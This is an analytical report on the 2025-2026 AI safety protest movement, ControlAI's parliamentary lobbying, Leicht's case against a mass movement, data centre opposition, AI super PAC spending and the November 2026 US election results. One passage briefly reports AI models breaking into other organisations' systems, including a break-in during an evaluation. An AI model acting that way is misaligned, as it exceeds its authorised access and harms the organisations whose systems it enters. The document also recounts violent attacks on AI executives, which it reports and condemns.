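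The Center for AI Safety published another statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI even though the company itself warned that such AI could escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signers and quoted one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, urging investors to think twice. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes that supporters of faster AI development also signed, including a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. The share sale still raised over 81 billion dollars, and the Associated Press reported that the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day.

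### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants to pause development of the most advanced AI and does not allow its members to break the law. Stop AI, a smaller group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of its members. In 2025, Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought companies could too easily ignore one-day protests. He later founded Stop the AI Race, which organises marches.

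| March, 2026 | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | About 300 at its peak | Company heads should publicly support a pause |
| San Francisco, March | 200 or so at most | Company heads should promise to pause if all the others do |
| San Francisco, July | About 350 | An end to the AI race |
| San Francisco, 14 November | About 150 | A treaty between the United States and China |
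| London, 21 November | About 1,000 | A pause and tighter regulation |

The February figure comes from Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, which adds that a PauseAI protest in London the previous summer drew only a few dozen people. The March figure comes from Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The July figure comes from *San Francisco*, an article on the partisan German site rf-news that called the march the largest of its kind in American history. Agence France-Presse counted the crowd on 14 November, when organisers had also announced rallies in about 20 cities. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) puts the last march at roughly 1,000 people, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports only "hundreds".

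London's turnout grew quickly, but even the November march was only slightly larger than the average county rally of the Tea Party, which held hundreds of rallies on one day. No one can trace a law or company decision to these protests. Days after the San Francisco rally for a treaty, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December 2026 that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but that he gave no details.

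### Who joins

The marchers in San Francisco that March were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer, even though it also cites a Seismic Foundation finding that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI in the United States, has said that protests are small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". That may be true of the researchers and engineers who make up much of the AI safety community, which is a reason to recruit outside it.

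Some organisers have started to bring in people with other concerns about AI. The February march in London was a joint effort with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The march attracted people worried about art, work and democracy as well as safety. In San Francisco that July, many marchers said they feared for their jobs after recent layoffs at technology companies.

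Three protesters who spoke to reporters at the November march in London all talked about extinction, even though it was the weakest of the messages in Social Change Lab's British trial. A message that fails with most people can still draw a crowd this size, since 1,000 marchers are about one in 70,000 Britons. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug held its own march about data centres and jobs. Reliable turnout figures for both kinds of march would show which message draws more people.

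### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, asks politicians for a meeting and then asks them to sign a statement. The statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the British government should keep its promise to set binding rules for the most powerful systems. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that about three advisers collected 125 signatures between December 2024 and May 2026, 93 from members of the UK Parliament and 32 from members of the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

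The post's two writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judge it one of the fastest at winning over parliamentarians. It won over 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. But Zero Hour asked politicians to back a particular bill, while ControlAI mostly asked them to hold the government to its own promise, which is easier to sign, especially for Labour members.

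The clearest legislative success in the comparison was the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. It won the signatures of 412 members of Parliament, but it also had the support of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their representatives. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent just over 10,000 emails, which the post credits with only five to ten signatures. Companies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI over roughly the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI.

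On Schumaker's scale of government responses, ControlAI has gained access and reached the agenda. According to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading the campaign there. ControlAI also advised on an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. In September, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill ControlAI had written to ban superintelligence, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the government had rejected the shutdown power and that Sobel's bill lacked government backing and was unlikely to get much further.

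The British government changed its tone on 30 November, nine days after PauseAI's march. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point and promised to seek an international agreement on human control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* credits briefings from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that an AI-enabled cyberattack had also just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Two years of briefings for parliamentarians may have made them more receptive, but no public evidence shows that those briefings influenced Burnham.

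### Groups that speak for one constituency

Encode, which a teenager founded in 2020 to speak for young people about AI, has the best claim to have helped pass a law. It was an official sponsor of California's SB 53, meaning it helped a legislator write and promote the bill. Encode itself describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as a central figure behind the law, but the governor's expert panel and Anthropic's endorsement also helped.

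Encode also had some influence on Anthropic in October 2026, after the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws. Calvin criticised Anthropic in public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said the company would revise the wording on state laws (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The timing suggests that criticism caused the change, but Calvin was one critic among many, and the company promised only a new draft.

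Workers have had a clearer effect on companies. In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, according to Waging Nonviolence. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that limits how studios can use it. In both cases, the protesters could withhold work their employers needed, which outside protesters cannot do.

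### Threats and violence

In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a member of Stop AI allegedly made a threat. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man and found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". The man said he had come to warn someone, and police did not arrest him.

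The suspect in the Altman case had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum over about two years. A co-founder of Stop AI said the suspect had also asked on its server whether he could discuss violence, and never returned after moderators told him they would ban him for it. *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, in The Straits Times, reports the co-founder's account. It also describes a separate attack in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 shots at the door of a councillor who had supported a data centre. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home, and Stop AI told its supporters to stick to nonviolent action.

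Nobody seems to have measured how the violence affected opinion. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) describes approving comments on social media, but those come only from people who chose to post. It also cites a Gallup survey in which the share of young people angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent, but Gallup published it in March, before the attacks. In June, Pew found Americans about as worried about AI as a year earlier. Pew did not ask about campaign groups, which the violence could have harmed without changing anyone's view of AI.

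### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thought AI safety already had two assets, real but vague public support and the credibility of its experts, and that a badly built movement would put both at risk. No mass movement exists yet, so events since then can test only parts of his argument.

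Leicht began with the problem that useful demands keep changing. A limit on the computing power used to train a model, for example, becomes less useful once companies find other ways to improve it. Specialists can switch to a new proposal quickly, but people who have marched for one demand tend to see a switch as a betrayal. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one demand but could not transfer their support to another cause.

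Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says that groups in the climate movement use very different tactics but agree on the goal of limiting warming. A movement on AI could likewise call for an end to the race towards superintelligence and let specialists work out the details. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI able to endanger national security by overpowering or evading human authorities, wording meant to keep the bill from going out of date, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The definition should survive changes in technology, but it is hard to enforce because a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it. Someone would still have to turn the movement's demand into workable rules, and the marchers might reject them.

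Leicht also argued that a movement would be unable to tell whether it was making progress. Road safety campaigners could keep their aim clear as they moved from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction that way. He wrote that if companies stopped releasing their most powerful models and used them only internally, campaigners might celebrate a change that made things worse.

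Failures have at least become easier to see since then. AI models have broken into other organisations' systems, and California now requires developers to report serious incidents. But Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* points out that the California law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during an evaluation. A fall in reported incidents could also mean either safer models or worse reporting, and nobody has fully answered Leicht on this point.

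### Who would take over the movement?

Leicht expected grievances about jobs, the environment or the power of big companies to take over the movement, because most recruits would care more about these than about losing control of AI. The November 2026 elections partly support him. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says the safety campaigners made gains because they translated the fear of extinction into everyday concerns. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* warns that voters gave a clearer verdict on data centres than on AI itself, and that local bans would only move construction elsewhere.

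Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the organised groups that show up will shape the law. If he is right, safety advocates who stay out of a broad coalition would leave it to people who never mention extinction. Populists have competed with the safety argument, but they have also adopted it. Sanders, who has spent his career attacking the power of billionaires, now wants to ban superintelligence. At a gathering in Washington in September 2026, he and Bannon both called for laws to slow AI.

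The movement could also undergo elite capture, in which a well-placed minority takes over a public process, institution or movement for its own ends. After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic and OpenAI joined the calls for regulation and promoted their own plans for oversight. If the public came to see those plans as what the movement had wanted, the companies would have captured the movement without taking part in its marches.

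### Does organised support look fake?

Leicht argued that politicians court a few thousand marchers because they may represent a much larger public, not for the marchers' own votes. If politicians learn that a well-funded group recruited the marchers, he argued, they will discount them and perhaps all other public support as well. He thought the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws depended on opposition that looked genuine, and added in a footnote that PauseAI's part had been too small to undermine that impression.

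Opponents of campaigns about AI do attack their funding. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, has dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda that "dark money" pays for. But successful movements have nearly always had organisers and funds, as the Montgomery bus boycott did. In the Michigan experiment on an anti-bullying bill, phone calls arranged by an organisation still won legislators' votes, although the legislators may not have known who was behind the calls. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, says the group's job is to channel support that already exists, and politicians who doubt this can look at a poll.

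This is the weakest part of Leicht's case about people, but he has a better point about money. Calvin told Axios that Alex Bores was polling in the single digits in his congressional primary before Leading the Future attacked him, and that he lost by only a few thousand votes (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin is an ally of Bores, whose supporters also spent heavily. Still, Leicht warned in *The Flood* (July 2026) that donors who care about AI safety could provoke a similar backlash by spending too narrowly and visibly.

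### Blaming experts for protesters

Leicht's last objection was that the public would blame experts for protesters' mistakes. Few people can tell AI safety groups apart, and the same donors often fund researchers and activists. The radical flank studies lend his objection some support, because moderates benefit most when the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. After the attack on Altman's home, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the rhetoric of the "pause/stop crowd" was out of control.

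The Center for AI Safety has already had to protect itself from association with violent rhetoric. It parted with John Sherman little more than two weeks after he became its director of public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

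Yet the damage to experts seems to have been limited. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at the San Francisco march in March 2026, three weeks before the attack. That September, he went to Washington to meet one member of Congress and ended up answering questions from about six. Experts had also been warning of extinction long before anyone marched, so avoiding protest would not stop a violent person from acting on those warnings. Transformer argues that a movement would make violence less likely by giving angry people something lawful to do. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it for AI.

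### Narrow groups instead

Leicht would rather have many separate organisations, each speaking for a constituency such as young people, workers or artists, because a group with one issue is harder to take over and its mistakes do not reflect on AI safety experts. The defeat of the ban on state AI laws fits his proposal, since it owed much to governors, children's groups and musicians. His main example, the youth organisation Encode, fits less well, because its biggest success, SB 53, deals with catastrophic risk from the largest models, which is not specifically a youth issue.

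McCoy thinks AI safety can match the industry's power only by allying with people who have their own reasons to fight. He and Leicht both want unions and parents involved, and differ mainly over whether those groups should join a common movement. If the groups stay separate, each could settle for its own demand. A musicians' union might accept a good copyright law and stop campaigning, and no constituency has a special interest in having dangerous models tested.

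Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support and defeated a trade on which much of the economy depended. It suggests that a movement and quiet expert work can help each other. But the campaign took 20 years, from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to the act that abolished the trade in 1807, and many people who want to pause AI do not think they have that long.

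## Data centre opposition and the 2026 US elections

Marches about advanced AI drew a few hundred people, while opponents of data centres filled council meetings and stopped projects. In February 2026, for example, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to remove data centres from the permitted uses of a site, less than two weeks after a proposal to build one there became public. More than 300 people had come to a room built for 80, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

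### Why data centres brought people out

People who live near a proposed data centre know where it would stand, what it might do to their water, electricity bills and sleep, and which officials can refuse it. Suppose that 300 residents at a meeting raise the chance of refusal by 30 percentage points, or a tenth of a point each. A resident who expects the data centre to cost them $20,000, mostly in the value of their house, gets an expected return of $20 for one evening. In the earlier example of a national AI law, a citizen who gave $50 got back a fortieth of a cent. Twenty dollars may not be worth an evening either, but it is close enough that anger, or a neighbour asking them to come, could persuade the resident to attend.

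Neighbours also know one another before any campaign starts, and such personal ties were important in recruiting marchers for the Dutch peace movement. But nobody seems to have measured how much such ties matter in disputes over data centres.

A known site and a local burden cannot fully explain the opposition, since all the communities McAdam and Boudet studied had both and only one produced a movement. Some welcomed their energy project for its jobs. A data centre offers few permanent jobs, typically 30 to 60 according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), which covers Georgia. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce says data centres supported 69,600 jobs in that state in 2025, but its figure includes construction work.

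Secrecy has made people angrier. Developers in Georgia have filed the same proposal in several places at once to see which would approve it fastest or offer the most generous incentives. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that city commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta by an emergency vote, which let them skip the usual three readings. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted Reddit posts opposing data centres by theme and put about a third of them in a group about secrecy, contested approvals and community resistance.

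Opponents have also learned from one another. A statewide coalition in Ohio helped more than a dozen communities draft ballot measures. The number of active opposition groups nationwide grew from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Some energy industry commentators suspect national environmental donors of funding groups that look spontaneous, and a developer in Utah claimed that someone had bused opponents in. Some groups probably do get outside money, but passing a local ballot measure still requires a majority of local voters.

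Most of this opposition is not about AI itself. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or its industry, and 10 percent utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Opposition has also grown much faster than concern about AI. Americans were roughly split on local data centres in 2025, and 75 percent opposed them a year later in a poll for the news outlet Heatmap, while concern about AI barely rose on Pew's measure. Unease about AI still plays a part, since voters who expected AI to help society were more open to a data centre nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

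New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, only in a weakened form. In July 2026, however, she paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium of its kind.

### How many projects have they stopped?

*Q1 2026* (2026), by the research firm Data Center Watch, lists at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. They were worth about $130 billion, roughly the total value for all of 2025. The delayed projects may still go ahead, although some news reports said that towns had stopped all 75. For April to June, the firm counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The number of opposition groups had also levelled off at 843, although opponents held 142 protests in 42 states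 on one weekend in July.

Heatmap, which counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, puts the total for the first nine months of 2026 at more than $260 billion, half of it in the last three months (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). That leaves about $130 billion for January to June, which is compatible with the $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed. For July to September, however, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, so the totals depend partly on how each tracker treats the rest.

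About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 had been cancelled by October, according to Heatmap. Nobody has published the cancellation rate for unopposed projects for comparison, and some of the contested ones would have failed anyway. The Georgia evidence raises another problem. If a developer files the same proposal in three towns and builds in one, a tracker could record two cancellations even though the national number of data centres is unchanged.

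Data centres have also met opposition outside the United States. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centres. Residents of Seoul's Geumcheon district have protested for months against a data centre there. In July, officials announced that proposed sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

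### What voters approved in November

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. Published counts of the results differ mainly because some were made earlier than others. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 33 restrictive measures had passed by early the next morning, which is probably the source of reports of "more than 30". The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Ballotpedia and CNBC tally in which voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 measures. A later count in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* has 44 of 47, with two results outstanding. Trackers also disagree about what counts as a data centre measure, because some measures covered all large developments.

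The industry's one victory in all these counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Voters there declined to require public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, in 18 communities. Four of them were in the city of Wilmington, which voted separately on four parcels of land. The table sorts them using the list in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

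| What the Ohio measures did | Number | Share voting against data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 3 | 76–82% |
| Banned data centres above 7.5 or 25 megawatts | 8 | 61–80% |
| Reversed a rezoning next to a proposed site | 4 | At least 79% |
| Set up a review of high-impact developments | 2 | 53–60% |
| Required a citywide vote on large developments | 1 | 55% |
| Set conditions on tax incentives and noise | 1 | 87% |
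| Rejected an agreement with a developer | 1 | 82% |
| Advised a village against allowing data centres | 1 | 87% |

The bans averaged 73 percent, better than the three measures that set up a review or a vote for large developments in general. Voters may have been less keen on rules that could also apply to a factory or a warehouse. The communities also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

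The result of 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition to data centres, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But in the exit poll, 76 percent of voters nationwide said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, so many other towns would probably have voted the same way.

Voters also punished officials. In Piqua, at least 70 percent voted to recall each of three commissioners who had approved Meta's data centre, including the mayor and vice mayor. Urbana recalled its mayor with 73 percent of the vote. These recalls give council members elsewhere in Ohio who are considering a developer's offer a much more vivid warning than a poll could.

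The measures will have less effect on projects already under way. WVXU expects most of those with permits to proceed, and Piqua's officials could not say whether the new ban affected Meta's project. The developer Thor Equities sued Urbana in June after the city changed its zoning and imposed a moratorium. Thor has offered to pay the city $50 million for permission to build. Urbana could owe more than $100 million in damages if it continues to fight the suit and loses.

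Measures outside Ohio varied just as much. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban, reversible only by another public vote, on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). A Maine measure imposed a 180-day pause. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that such votes may send jobs and investment elsewhere, but accepts that the decision belongs to local communities.

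### The money

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence how strictly AI is regulated. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit after the election, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. These success rates, 59 and 85 percent, are a poor guide to influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it.

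These totals add up to $117 million, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future also spent outside those races, including over $2 million to help elect Florida's governor, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The sources probably also differ in which groups and kinds of spending they include. Either total is much smaller than the $445 million or more that Elon Musk put into the election.

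The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the lead Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second despite this advantage in spending. Voters did not clearly reject his cause, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Defeating Bores could still have been worth $8 million to the industry if it frightened other legislators. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a group that wants less money in politics, told The New Republic that Leading the Future had copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of spending early and heavily to scare people into complying. But the victory also hurt the network. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the network's only named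 Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would give no more.

In the general election, both networks mostly stayed out of close races. The exception was South Carolina, where allies of Leading the Future tried to save the Republican senator Darline Graham in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that they spent $4.8 million through a new super PAC called Building the Future. Bloomberg reported "more than $4.1 million", which may come from an earlier set of filings. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The money was not enough to save Graham, but Republicans also lost in many places where no AI group spent anything, so her defeat does not prove that the spending backfired.

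Donors cannot be sure what their money will buy even when their candidate wins. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Access to these politicians is still useful to the industry because it mostly wants to stop or soften bills, which is easier than passing them. The industry is therefore more likely to benefit from its spending through amendments to bills in 2027 than through the 2026 election results.

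### Is Anthropic's money a form of elite capture?

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's advocacy arm in 2026, according to The New Republic. This makes Anthropic one of the largest funders of the campaign for regulation that may soon apply to it. Whether this is elite capture depends on whether Anthropic's goals differ from those of the public it claims to help.

Anthropic could gain from rules that it already follows but its rivals do not, and many supporters of regulation disliked its draft federal bill. Its money also affects which advocates of regulation reach Congress. In North Carolina, a super PAC of Public First, which Anthropic funds, spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, fend off a challenger from her left.

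On the other side, Public First says it supports state and local AI laws, and it opposes federal attempts to freeze them without adequate safeguards. It spent more on Bores than on almost anything else, and the RAISE Act applies to Anthropic. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so spending money to elect candidates who agree does not obviously move policy away from what the public wants. McGlynn would prefer that none of these groups existed, but as long as the courts allow them, he wants some of the money to support regulation.

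This case does not meet the strict test for capture, because no federal policy has yet moved in Anthropic's direction. A fair test would use issues on which the company and other advocates of regulation disagree, such as whether a federal law should override state laws. If the members whom Public First helped elect vote with the company on those issues, and against groups that take no money from the industry, the suspicion of capture will look much stronger. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with union backing that launched in June, makes candidates who want regulation less dependent on one company by giving them another source of support.

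### Was it the first AI election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of them had campaigned against data centres. Aidan Yao, an analyst at the asset manager Amundi, told Reuters that the vote looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group with industry ties, dismissed such talk as "wish-casting" in an interview for Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

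People who call 2026 an AI election rely mostly on the exit poll NBC News published. In it, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. That total of 56 percent looks less like a majority voting on AI when compared with the results for other issues in the national exit poll, which Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduces.

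| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| Iran war | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

AI came last of the five issues. Voters rated each issue separately and could call all of them crucial. The percentages who called each issue crucial or major add up to 382, so the average voter gave nearly four of the five that rating. In an October New York Times and Siena poll that made voters choose one issue, fewer than 1 percent said that AI and data centres mattered most to their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute also cites a recent Gallup poll in which the issue ranked tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change.

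State results also cast doubt on whether the question measured how far the issue had decided people's votes. If it did, Ohio should have stood out, because it had half of the country's ballot measures on data centres and a Senate race full of advertisements about them. Yet 55 percent of Ohio voters called AI and data centres crucial or major, slightly below the national figure and close to the 53 percent in Mississippi, which had neither.

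The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one item, so voters worried about extinction and those worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer.

Ohio's Senate race is the contest that data centres are most likely to have decided. The Democrat, Sherrod Brown, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and blamed him for the number of them in the state. Brown won by 50 percent to 45.1, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The result would have changed if about one voter in 40 had switched to Husted. Data centres could have swayed that many people, because Brown linked them to electricity prices, and voters persuaded by that argument might well have told pollsters that the cost of living was their main concern.

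But Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in places without data centres. In a preliminary survey of voters, people aged 18 to 29 had moved 35 points towards them since 2024. The war with Iran and the price of petrol and food were enough to hurt the party in power. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped issuing new permits for data centres before the election and lost to Gina Hinojosa anyway. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, thought an earlier and firmer stand would have helped Abbott, but probably not enough for him to win.

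The survey of 1,000 Americans offers some evidence for a national effect. Among opponents of data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House district and 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. However, people who had already turned against Trump may have come to oppose data centres because he was praising them. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but that Republicans still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

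Transformer's judgement that AI decided few votes outside local contests fits these results best. AI was clearly decisive in the local contests, since a national issue such as war would not lead voters to recall a city commissioner. Elsewhere, it probably added somewhat to the appeal of a Democratic message about prices and corruption that was already working.

Politicians may draw stronger conclusions about how data centres affected the election than the evidence supports, and those conclusions could matter more for policy than the true size of the effect. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Members of Congress who think Husted lost because of data centres will be wary of the industry whether or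 not they are right.

### What had changed by December 2026

The election has not yet produced a federal law on AI. The White House accord was reached in September, before the election, so the result cannot have caused it, though fear of the result may have. The accord is a promise to the president, not a law, so any of the six companies could miss the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor without breaking the law.

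When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will take over the committees and be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval or 60 Senate votes. Their committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The request is not binding, but a subpoena for the same information would be. According to National Law Review, investigations will probably come well before any broad legislation, and Congress has become much less likely to override state AI laws.

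The table gives the position of the main measures in early December.

| Measure | Position | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans and zoning rules | Voters approved about 40 in November | To survive lawsuits such as the one in Urbana |
| New York's pause on permits for large data centres | In force since July | Nothing, but it rests on an executive order |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | The companies to keep their word |
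| Moratorium on new data centres in Texas | The governor-elect has promised one | Action after she takes office |
| Ohio constitutional ban above 25 megawatts | Campaigners are collecting signatures | A place on the 2027 ballot and a majority |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades | A House committee approved it by 52 to 0 in July | Both houses and the president |
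| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Bills with some support in both parties | Both houses and the president |
| CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable when an AI does something that would be illegal for a person | A discussion draft | A sponsor to introduce it, then both houses and the president |

Bills that the present Congress does not pass expire in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee in charge of most AI legislation, has published principles for a safety law. They include enforceable standards, independent audits before a model's release and compulsory incident reporting. Democrats disagree about whether to add licences, liability or new taxes.

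Each of these bills faces the filibuster and then a president who has opposed binding safety rules and stays in office until January 2029. Overriding his veto would take many Republican votes. Supporters could instead attach a measure to a defence or spending bill that the president does not want to veto, as Republican leaders tried with their proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. A serious accident, or Republican fears of another defeat, could also make him more willing to sign.

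The unanimous committee vote suggests that the Ratepayer Protection Act has the best chance of attracting enough Republican votes. It addresses the complaint that brought many people to the polls in Ohio, but it would apply to data centres in the same way whether they trained dangerous models or stored photographs.
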